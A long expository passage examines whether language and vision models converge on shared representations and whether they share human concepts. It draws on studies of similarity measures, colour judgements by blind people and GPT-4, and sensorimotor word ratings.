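Suppose that every event has exactly one image and one description. Two images then occur together as often as the matching descriptions, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a pair is the same whether we compute it from images or from text. Some learners are trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such learner represents observations so that the similarity between any two equals their PMI plus a constant. One such learner trained on images and another trained on text would then arrive at the same similarities without exchanging any information.

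The argument depends on the one-to-one assumption, which Huh and colleagues admit fails in practice. A description can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" as easily as those words do. Huh and colleagues suggest that the less information two kinds of data share, the less closely their representations can match. In a preliminary test, the two kinds of model matched more closely when the captions were longer and more detailed.

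*Reality and Practice* accepts the convergence but objects to calling it Platonic. The mathematics concerns only relations between items and how often things occur together, so it supports convergence on a shared system of use. This seems right, and such convergence would be enough for a structural match between concepts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the claim to networks that predict how a scene will change, and reports some convergence, limited by the networks' design.

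### Why bigger networks score higher

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from the measures. The first problem is width, the number of values a network uses for each item. With many columns and few items, some columns of one table will rise and fall with columns of the other by chance, and CKA counts this as similarity. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with as many columns as rows, CKA is about 0.5. The widest language model in the comparison with images used about 8,000 values for each of 1,024 captions.

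The second problem is that deeper networks tend to look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should correspond to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each provide 900 scores to choose from, while two with 10 layers each provide 100. If the scores are due to chance, the highest of 900 will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

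Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling, much as we did with the four foods. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. They then find the score $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

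A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, while a perfect 1 stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of image and caption data as Huh and colleagues. Before the correction, CKA scores correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in scores with model size. For the overlap of ten nearest neighbours, where chance agreement doesn't depend on width, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close items as similar showed no alignment after correction, which suggests that the models place the same items near each other but not at the same distances.

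Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two spaces with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse doesn't hold. The correction removes much of the evidence for global convergence, though it can't prove that there is none.

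### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbourhood result shows fine-grained agreement. With only 1,024 images to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In that case both models will pick it, whatever features they rely on. With a million images, the vision model can pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but the models no longer pick the same car.

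Adding images and captions to the collection reduced the overlap when the number of neighbours was fixed. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision model, and those in a version of the language model OpenLLaMA was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When the neighbourhood was instead the closest 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap hardly changed.

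One objection is that the test became stricter. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 items, but the closest one in 1.5 million when there are 15 million items. Any two systems that differ slightly might fail to agree on so fine a distinction. Relative to chance, the evidence that the two models are related also became stronger, because an overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items is about 12,000 times what chance would give, compared with 14 times for the original 1,024.

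Koepke and colleagues reply that they are testing whether models converge on one representation, not whether the models are related. Identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap below 1 per cent counts against convergence, even if it is far above chance. They also ran the stricter test on pairs of models that receive the same kind of data. As the collection grew to a million items, the overlap between two vision models or two language models fell by at most half. Between image and text models, the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell about fiftyfold. This answers the objection well, because it shows that two imperfectly matched models can pass the test.

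A caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so the comparison could still underestimate the overlap. Koepke and colleagues therefore used another model to write new captions of about 500 words. The longer captions increased the overlap, but it still fell as the collection grew. In further tests, the benefit of longer captions levelled off at 100 to 250 words, even though language models that read the same captions agreed closely with one another. So missing detail explains part of the gap, and the rest seems to come from how the two kinds of model organise the detail they have.

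Gröger and colleagues interpret the surviving agreement among ten neighbours as local structure that outlasts the loss of global structure. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours among 1,024 items is a large neighbourhood, and think that both results reflect the same agreement about broad categories. Their interpretation is more convincing, since the overlap disappears when the neighbourhood is small. It doesn't undermine the correction for width and depth, which they also use.

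The contrast between broad and fine distinctions may still be too simple. Koepke and colleagues also compared models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and expressed the agreement between image and text models as a share of the agreement between two vision models. Measured by RSA, that share was 51 to 58 per cent over all the images and 77 to 85 per cent within single categories, where the distinctions are finer. Averaging each category into one point gave a correlation of 0.79 between the image and text models, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So the agreement about categories is incomplete, and there is some agreement within them. Koepke and colleagues describe the result as overlapping *Umwelten*, a biologist's word for the worlds that different animals perceive.

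They also checked whether newer language models follow the trend Huh and colleagues found. Across 55 models, neighbour overlap still rose to some extent with scores on tests close to predicting text, but on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the strongest models had less overlap than the earlier trend implied. So better answers from newer models are not by themselves a reason to expect a closer match with vision models.

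### Similar ratings, different patterns

Unlike these studies, which compare machines with other machines, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people. The researchers wrote or collected 240 sentences, including idioms such as "bite the bullet", sarcasm, jokes, slang such as "This food is gas", and altered versions such as "eat the bullet". Four language models and a final sample of 211 students rated sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic, sentimental or loud.

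The researchers first averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the averages. In the second of two studies, GPT-4 had an overall correlation of 0.76 with people. The researchers then treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as a point, calculated the distances between sentences, and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare GPT-4's table of distances with the human one. By this measure, GPT-4's correlation with people was lower, at 0.64, with larger differences on idioms and slang. Two halves of the human group had a higher correlation with each other, at 0.75 or above.

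A model that gave every idiom the average human ratings for idioms would match the averages perfectly on the first measure, but it would place them all at the same point and so miss every difference between them. RSA detects this failure, but it doesn't show that the models have different internal representations, because both measures are calculated from the same ratings. The pattern isn't universal, since a small Llama model in the first study did better on RSA (0.49) than on average ratings (0.31). Results didn't improve consistently with size across three Gemma models, but the largest had only 31 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about today's leading models.

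### Who brought what to whom

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) used brain scans to test whether models represent the meaning of a sentence as people do. Most sentences with similar meanings share words, so a model can match the brain well by representing the words alone. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* found that word meaning, rather than syntax, accounts for most of the match between networks and the brain's language areas. Fodor and colleagues therefore wrote 108 sentences in six groups, each with its own vocabulary. One group starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add words without changing who did what, and others swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

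Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner. For each person, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was for every pair of sentences, and then used RSA to compare these similarities with those from several models. Over all 5,778 pairs, every model had a positive correlation with activity in the language network, and the differences between word-averaging and language models were small. The results changed for the 918 pairs within a group, where the sentences shared most of their words:

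| Model | How it represents a sentence | Correlation with the language network |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | Averages the words and ignores their order | −0.204 |
| Language models (average of five) | Embeddings from the network | −0.045 |
| Meaning graph | A diagram of who did what to whom | 0.047 |
| Hybrid | A separate embedding for each role in the sentence | 0.070 |

The scores are negative because the first two methods treat sentences with swapped roles as very similar, while the brain responds to them differently. Fodor and colleagues conclude that language models don't combine words and structure into one representation of a sentence the way the brain does.

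The result applies only to the embeddings. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings of the difficult pairs correlated at 0.838 with those of 502 people, higher than any other method. The hybrid model also used GPT-4 to identify each word's role. So GPT-4 had access to information about roles, but the embeddings gave that information too little weight. Here the answers did better than the embeddings, but Llama 3's embeddings ranked the tastes of foods better than its answers did, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

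The brain data are also an uncertain standard for human meaning. For the difficult pairs, people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the scans, and the hybrid model's correlation was higher. All the correlations are small, and scans are noisy. A model could match people's judgements but not their scans, and it isn't obvious that the scans should decide whether it shares their concepts.

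### The world or the people who described it

If the representations of many systems do share some structure, that needs an explanation, which Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp discuss in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They accept that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain activity have a common structure, but take no position on whether it is becoming more widely shared or more accurate. They reject the further claim that it reveals what reality is fundamentally like.

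One of their reasons is that the structure includes things that don't exist. "Dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, as do the corresponding words in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents, even though there are no real dragons to produce these patterns. Another reason is that many of our words reflect how we sense things. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Data about what people call hot and cold therefore partly reflects how people sense temperature.

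Data that looks more objective also reflects human senses and choices. Ordinary cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, from about where our eyes are, and file formats throw away detail that we wouldn't notice. Engineers choose the range of an audio recording to suit human ears. Even brain scans reflect our ideas about which signals matter. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that text, images and sound share a structure because people made all of them, and people's experience of the world has patterns that turn up in whatever they make. An intelligence from another planet, with different senses, might not share that structure.

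The human origin of the data is a much bigger problem for the Platonic claim than for the claim that models share our concepts. If the common structure comes from human experience, then a model that learns it has learned something about how people sort things, but we couldn't conclude that any capable learner would learn the same structure. Ramidi and Scharp suggest testing this with simulated worlds whose structure the researchers know, and with data from other cultures and species. In a simulated world, researchers could remove information from one kind of data and see whether the match remains.

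A structural match does not make the content of two maps the same, however these tests turn out. The warehouse clerk's map of stock numbers would score 1 against the cook's map of fish on RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap, and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two would be 0. A match this close over hundreds of items would be good evidence that the clerk's records and the cook's judgements have a common source. But Newman's objection still applies, because none of these scores shows that the clerk's map is about fish. The two maps also have different bases. If a new fish arrived that no restaurant had yet ordered, the cook could taste it and place it on the map, but the clerk would have to wait for orders.

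## What words alone can teach about colour

Colour is a useful test of how far language can replace the senses. People can learn the shape of an elephant by handling a model of one, but nothing we hear, touch, smell or taste resembles red. Someone blind from birth has to learn about colour from other people's words, and so does a language model trained only on text. Comparing the two gives some idea of what words can teach about colour, both to a learner with a human brain and a human life and to one without them.

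### The inverted spectrum

A ripe tomato might look to you the way fresh grass looks to me, and grass the way a tomato looks to me. Allen notes in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that the philosopher John Locke described a version of this thought experiment, known as the inverted spectrum. We both learned to call tomatoes "red" and grass "green", so we use the words the same way, and it is hard to see how either of us could discover the difference.

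One reply is that we could discover a colour swap by asking people to compare colours. Suppose most people think a lemon is closer in colour to grass than to a tomato. If your reds and greens are swapped, the tomato looks to you as grass looks to everyone else, so you should say that the lemon is closer to the tomato. The swap would stay hidden only if it preserved every similarity between colours, as flipping a square preserves the distances between its corners. Human colour experience doesn't seem to be that symmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and yellow turns brown or olive when darkened, while dark blue still looks blue.

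Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, measured how much this asymmetry matters. They took nine equally vivid and equally bright hues, evenly spaced around a circle. In a standard geometric model of colour, there are eighteen ways to turn or flip this ring onto itself without changing the distances between hues. A program trying to match two such rings without labels therefore can't distinguish the right answer from seventeen wrong ones. Giving the program 64 times as many attempts didn't help, and neither would adding more hues around the same circle. Including paler and darker colours does help, because it breaks the symmetry.

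People's similarity judgements for the nine hues were not symmetrical. Xu and Kanan scored how much the table of distances changes when each hue takes the place of another further round the ring. The score was at most 0.003 in the geometric model but 0.26 for the human judgements. With enough attempts, the program matched the human-judged colours correctly every time. This supports the reply to the inverted spectrum, though some swaps would be harder to detect than a rotation. Of the relabellings they found that moved at least half the colours a long way, the one that changed the human distances least changed them by only 0.085.

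### What people blind from birth know

Locke also doubted that words could teach a blind person what colour is. He thought a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might suppose yellow was a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reviews evidence that he was wrong. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that only physical things have colours and that only eyes can perceive them. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

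Blind adults also know a good deal about how colours are related. In a 1978 study by G. S. Marmor, one of the earliest on this subject, and in several later ones, people blind from birth put red close to orange and far from blue and green. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they also know that colours form a circle. So they share at least part of the structure of sighted people's colour space, without any of the experiences that presumably gave rise to it.

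People blind from birth know much less about which things have which colours. Kim and colleagues asked 20 such people and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, by one aspect of appearance at a time. They compared how often each group put the same two animals together. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people consistently put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan in a white pile, and the pig and the flamingo in a pink one. The blind participants made no such piles and hardly agreed with one another.

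If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with one or two words and mostly chose the same ones, while their labels for shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. This inference works well for birds, which all have feathers and wings, and less well for hippos, which half of the blind participants thought had fur. It hardly works for colour, because animals of the same colour, such as polar bears, sheep and swans, may have little else in common.

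Another explanation of the result, which Locke might have given, is that blind people know shapes by touch, so a description such as "round" gives them something to remember, while "white" is only a word to them. Kim and colleagues can't fully rule this out. But it doesn't explain how blind people know so much about the relations between colours, which they also learn through words.

In a later study, Bedny's group explored the reasons behind colours by asking blind and sighted people how likely two things of the same type were to have the same colour. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that people born blind understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to match, and why. Both groups also thought two cars were less likely to match than two stop signs, and they made similar judgements about objects they had never come across. Yet across this research, only about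 half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, while all the sighted participants did. A person can therefore understand why bananas are alike in colour without knowing what colour they are.

Blind people who know an object's colour may use that knowledge differently from sighted people. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which blind and sighted people judged how similar everyday objects were. The two groups' judgements were highly correlated, but blind people were less likely to take colour into account. This was true even of those who could correctly say that bananas are yellow, and so had that fact as part of their concept of a banana.

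Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age tended to think red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do. The tendency was weaker in the blind group, which suggests that words convey some of this association and seeing colours strengthens it.

### A fairy-tale book and an instruction manual

Language models tend to have the opposite strengths. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, point out that modern models readily name the colours sighted people would give, such as brown for an aardvark and pink for an axolotl. Smaller models sometimes err by following word frequency too closely. People mention a banana's colour mostly when it is unusual, so a small model may say bananas are green. Text evidently contains many facts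 about the colours of particular things, but a person hears only a tiny fraction of what a model trains on and remembers much less of it.

Hauptman and colleagues tested whether blind people and GPT-4 could also estimate how many colours an object has, which people rarely state. In each of 30 pairs of man-made objects with similar shapes, one object had a reason to be colourful, such as a fairy-tale book or fruit sweets, and the other did not, such as an instruction manual or painkillers. Nineteen people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that had a reason to be colourful. The average correlation with a reference group of sighted people was 0.72 for other sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. GPT-4's correlation with each group was 0.50.

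Hauptman and colleagues also looked at how many more colours each group gave to one object in a pair than to the other. GPT-4's differences had a correlation of 0.60 with those of blind people and only 0.23 with those of sighted people, while the correlation between the two human groups was 0.51. The researchers take this as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways. With only 30 pairs, the gap between 0.60 and 0.23 could be mostly chance, so I would not give it much weight.

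The explanations differed too. Asked about the fairy-tale book, one sighted person said the ones at home were colourful, while a blind person reasoned that such books are for children and colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about the instruction manual by describing "most I've seen". The researchers used a version they describe as trained only on text, so it had presumably never seen a manual. A model can give the explanation a person would give even when that explanation can't be true of the model, as with its account of how it adds.

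### Ninety-three colours without labels

Hauptman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues as evidence that models trained only on text can reconstruct which colours are similar, for example that red is more like orange than like green. Later studies asked chat models to rate colours directly. One, which also covered other senses, used 23 colours and found correlations with human ratings as high as 0.8. But using a correlation means assuming that the model's red corresponds to our red, and the inverted spectrum calls that assumption into question.

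Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, therefore tried to match colours without labels, using the Gromov–Wasserstein method. They collected similarity ratings for pairs drawn from 93 colours, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour deficiency. They first compared people with other people. They repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 people, gave the program only each group's table of distances between colours, and counted how many colours it paired with the same colour in the other group.

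The program correctly matched an average of 51 per cent of the colours between two groups with typical vision, where chance is about 1 per cent. The correct match was among its top five for 94 per cent of the colours. It matched 57 per cent between two groups with colour deficiency, but only 3.8 per cent between a group with typical vision and a group with colour deficiency, probably because red and green shades lie close together in the colour-deficient groups' space.

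In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) had used the same ratings to test two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each model five times to rate the difference between every pair of colours from 0 to 7, then averaged the answers. For comparison, they included two standard ways of calculating the difference between colours. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, and LAB is a space designed so that distances reflect the differences people see. The table compares the results from both models and both calculations with the ratings from people with typical vision.

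| Compared with typical viewers | Correlation | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| People with red–green deficiency | 0.57 | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |
| Chance | 0 | 1 of 93 (1.08%) |

GPT-4's 91.4 per cent is far above the 51 per cent for two groups of people, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like each other. No participant rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so a group of 128 supplied fewer than five ratings per pair on average. The comparison with GPT-4 used all 426 people, which gave up to about 16 ratings per pair and a much less noisy table. The two studies also calculated the human distances differently.

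### How a good correlation can hide a failed match

LAB correlates with people nearly as well as GPT-4 does, yet the program matched only four of its colours. As in the example of fruits and vehicles, a model can get a good correlation from broad differences alone, such as those between greens and pinks. The program can match the colours without labels only if each colour's distances distinguish it from the other 92. In simulations for the 2025 study, Kawakita and colleagues kept the correlation at about 0.7 and got matches ranging from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

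The count of matched colours can also mislead, because it treats a near miss like any other error. GPT-3.5's mismatched colours were mostly paired with similar ones, so its score of 11.8 per cent understates how close its structure was to ours. LAB's errors were not like this. Xu and Kanan found that with these 93 colours some nearly identical pair always gets swapped, even when every other colour is close to its proper place. They recommend measuring how far each colour lands from its proper place. A good correlation is still informative when the matching score is low. LAB captures much of how people see colours, but not enough to identify them from their relations alone.

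### What GPT-4 had to go on

The researchers gave the models colour codes instead of words. A hex code such as FF0000 states how much red, green and blue light to mix, with two characters for each, so FF0000 means full red with no green or blue. The code specifies where a colour lies in relation to other colours, even if it has no name. "Without labels" therefore describes the matching program and not GPT-4, which was given the code for each colour it rated.

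If GPT-4 had only compared the amounts of light that the codes specify, it would have matched people about as badly as RGB did. It must have learned something about how the differences between codes relate to the differences people see, and Kawakita and colleagues think it learned this from its training data. But the experiment doesn't show that colour words such as "teal" and "maroon" would have been enough for it to learn this.

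It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 learned about colour from words alone, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of its training data. Hauptman and colleagues say the version they used was trained only on text, while Kawakita and colleagues say the slightly earlier version they tested may have learned from images as well. If GPT-4 did learn from images, GPT-3.5 is the better guide to what text can teach, and its match was much weaker. But GPT-3.5 was also less capable in general, so its weaker match may reflect its own limits more than those of text. When the researchers showed patches of colour to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the match was slightly worse than with codes.

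The participants came from an English-speaking region and the models presumably trained mostly on English, which may have helped the models match the participants. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, so the result concerns its ratings and not its internal representations. The two can differ, as they did for the tastes of foods. Both models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

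### Matched relations and matched experience

Allen objects that even if a model's colour judgements matched ours perfectly, this would not show that the model has colour experiences, just as a match between two people's judgements would not show that they have the same experiences. We can imagine a person who sorts and compares colours just as we do but has no experiences. The asymmetry of colour space would let us detect a swap among our own experiences. But someone might have experiences unlike any of ours, arranged in the same asymmetric pattern, and we couldn't detect this because their judgements would be the same as ours.

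Kawakita and colleagues largely agree. They think a structural match is necessary for two people to have the same experiences but not sufficient, and they use language models as their example of why it isn't. Measuring brain activity doesn't settle the matter either. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes a study of 15 people whose brains responded to reds, greens and yellows in similar ways. Andreas Bartels, one of the researchers, said the findings couldn't show how it feels to see red.

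If having the concept of red requires having seen red, a model trained only on words lacks the concept. But so do people blind from birth, even though they know how red relates to other colours and why stop signs are all the same colour. That requirement seems too strict, since blind people can talk about red things, reason about them and be right or wrong. If experience isn't required, a model's lack of it isn't enough to show that the model lacks our concept.

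A structural match also can't be what we ordinarily mean by sharing a concept. GPT-4 matched typical viewers on 85 colours, and people with red–green deficiency matched them on seven. Hardly anyone would conclude that GPT-4 shares our concept of red and a colour-blind person doesn't. The colour-blind person learned the word "red" around red things, can tell many of them from other things by sight, and defers to other people about the rest.

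Sighted people and language models also base their colour concepts on different things. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that children judged the similarity of colours much as adults did, even though children's understanding and use of colour names change a great deal as they grow up. Sighted people therefore seem to have much of the structure in place before they master the words. A model trained on text has to learn it from words that sighted people chose because of what they saw.

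## How different senses and bodies lead to different concepts

Blind and sighted people base their colour concepts on different things, but they still share most of their senses, a human body and a way of life. Other animals differ from us far more. Koepke and colleagues borrowed the word *Umwelt* for their models from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. In the early twentieth century he used it to mean the world as a given creature can sense and act on it. Two creatures in the same meadow have different Umwelten if their senses pick up different things or their bodies let them do different things there.

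### A bee and a person in one meadow

Honeybees have three kinds of colour receptor, as most people do, but bees' receptors respond best to green, blue and ultraviolet light. Bees therefore see ultraviolet, which we can't, and hardly see deep red. In Gärdenfors's terms, each species has a quality dimension that the other lacks. The table gives an invented example that scores four things from 0 to 10 on how strongly they reflect each kind of light.

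| | Red | Green | Blue | Ultraviolet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First yellow flower | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Second yellow flower | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Red flower | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black seed head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a person senses only the first three columns and a bee only the last three. The distance between the two yellow flowers is 0 for the person and 7 for the bee, while the distance between the red flower and the seed head is 8 for the person and 0 for the bee. The bee splits a category that we treat as one because it senses a dimension we don't, and it merges two that we keep separate because it lacks a dimension we have. As with the pebble-sorters, a talking bee and a person would never notice this difference if they had encountered only the first yellow flower and the seed head.

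With an ultraviolet camera, the person could learn to sort the yellow flowers as the bee does, though on a different basis. So a creature that lacks a sense can still learn a distinction if it gets the information some other way. A language model trained only on text lacks every sense and relies on human writers as the person relies on the camera, but writers describe only some of what they sense.

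Uexküll thought that what a creature can do matters as much as what it can sense. He reported that bees prefer landing on stars and crosses to landing on circles and squares, and suggested that they treat open shapes as flowers in bloom and closed ones as buds, which offer them no food. We group stools, benches and armchairs together because we can sit on them, so a creature that couldn't sit would have little reason to do the same.

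### Whether concepts consist of experience

Nearly everyone accepts that senses and bodies affect which concepts a creature acquires. Grounded cognition is the stronger view that concepts consist partly of sensory and motor experience. On this view, thinking of an apple reactivates the sight of its redness, its sweet taste or the crunch of biting into it (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025, *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*). The opposing view is that concepts are amodal, meaning they have no sensory format. An amodal concept of an apple resembles an apple no more than the word "apple" does. If concepts are amodal, a system that got the same information from text could in principle have the same concept, but it would lack part of the concept if concepts consist partly of experience.

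Brain scans give grounded cognition some support, because understanding the word "kick" activates areas similar to those active when a person kicks. But this activity could be a by-product of understanding the word. The behavioural evidence is also mixed. In one well-known experiment, people responded faster when the direction in a sentence matched the movement they had to make, either towards or away from the body. This happened even with abstract sentences such as "she told you the story". Researchers have cited the effect in support of three rival theories, and Friedrich and colleagues see this as a sign that the field tests its ideas poorly. When 18 laboratories later tried to replicate one version of the experiment, they found no effect.

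Abstract concepts are a difficulty for the view, since nobody can see or touch justice. Its supporters reply that experience includes emotions, bodily feelings, social situations and awareness of one's own thinking. For example, someone might grasp truth by hearing that there is a cup on the table, looking, and noticing that what they see matches what they heard. People may also understand abstract things through concrete ones, as when they speak of love as a journey. According to Friedrich and colleagues, most researchers now accept a hybrid view, in which people use both experience and amodal representations, depending on the task.

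This use of "grounded" differs from the referential grounding that Coelho Mollo and Millière consider central. Grounded cognition is a theory about the basis of human concepts, so it could be true even if a model's words refer to the same things as ours.

### Rating 4,442 words

If human concepts consist partly of experience, a model that learned from text should differ from people most where the senses and the body are involved. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this using existing ratings from thousands of people of about 4,442 words on 18 features. Six features concern the senses, such as how much people experience "flower" by smelling, and five concern movements of parts of the body. The other seven, such as pleasantness, size and how easy something is to imagine, don't refer to a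 particular sense or movement.

The researchers asked four models the same questions. They describe GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as trained on images too. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons (features × models) | Model–human similarity not detectably below human–human similarity |
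|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

All six of the sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4, which also matched people on all seven of the other features.

This test is fairly easy to pass. One person's ratings are erratic, so a model that gives typical ratings can match a person's ratings better than another person can. The researchers also had only 105 pairs of people for each sensory feature and 196 for each motor feature, compared with 22,730 for each of the other features. A real difference is easier to miss with fewer pairs, which should have produced more apparent matches for the senses and the body. There were fewer matches, so the decline is probably real.

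Rating one feature at a time can miss how features combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles because of how it looks and tastes. Qihui Xu and colleagues therefore also used representational similarity analysis. The two OpenAI models again matched people best on non-sensorimotor features and worst on motor ones, while the two Google models did about equally badly on sensory and motor features.

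The paper offers two explanations for the weakness on motor features. Writers may seldom describe movements, or concepts of actions may depend more on having a body. The paper supports the second explanation with evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. The ratings can't show which explanation is correct.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in features closely related to sight in people's ratings, including touch and ease of imagining. The strength of this relation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models, and about 26 per cent between the Google models. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and GPT-4's training data is uncertain. Still, there is no obvious reason for a general improvement to favour visual features.

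In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far we can separate language from sensory experience. If people have already put much of what they sense into words, a text-only model learns indirectly from human senses. Its successes would then show that a learner can do without senses of its own if it can read what others with senses have written.

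### Whose experience a rating describes

Qihui Xu and colleagues first asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses or the body, but kept getting replies that the models had no biological body. So they changed the question to how much "human beings" experience things this way. A correct answer to the new question is a fact about people, and a model could give it without sharing their concepts. Similarly, a botanist could accurately rate how much hundreds of flowers stand out to a bee in ultraviolet light without having a bee's concept of a flower.

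If the question were about the model's own experience, a text-only model would presumably be correct to give every word the lowest rating for every sense. Its ratings would then match people's very poorly.

The researchers reply that a model's answers still have to come from its internal representations, which it learned from human writing, so the answers reflect the concepts that people share. This is a good defence of the claim that text contains a lot of information about human concepts, but it doesn't show that smell plays any part in the model's own concept of a flower. Poor matches between a model's answers and people's are easier to interpret. A model that can't identify which words people associate with moving their legs is missing something that people know, whatever its own concepts are like.

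### What comes to mind

Another approach is to give the model a word and see what it produces, without mentioning any kind of experience. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) did this with 21 models, using two experiments that psychologists had run with people. In the first, the models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" is sensorimotor, "joy" is an internal state, "friends" is social and "sun" is a verbal association.

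| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The correlations measure whether a model gives a certain kind of answer, such as an emotion, for the same words as a group of people does. A model could mention emotions as often as people do and still score badly if it mentioned them for "theory" and people mentioned them for "adventure". The ceiling is an estimate of how well two separate groups of people would agree. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, even though they came from different companies.

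The second experiment used different words and categories, and the task was to give five clues that would let a partner guess the word. For the 235 abstract words, the best model reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. The models did better on the 119 concrete words, scoring between 0.36 and 0.53, but the score between groups of people was again 0.92. These results only partly support Chlapanis and colleagues' conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

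The researchers tested several other explanations for the gap between models and people. Asking for 12 properties instead of four made little difference. Asking three leading models to recall their own experiences of the thing lowered their scores, perhaps because they have no such experiences. Asking them to write what an ordinary person would say raised two of the three scores, but neither above 0.34. Versions of two small models without fine-tuning matched people somewhat better, at 0.41 and 0.45, so fine-tuning may account for part of the gap. Models that could process images did no better than similar models that couldn't.

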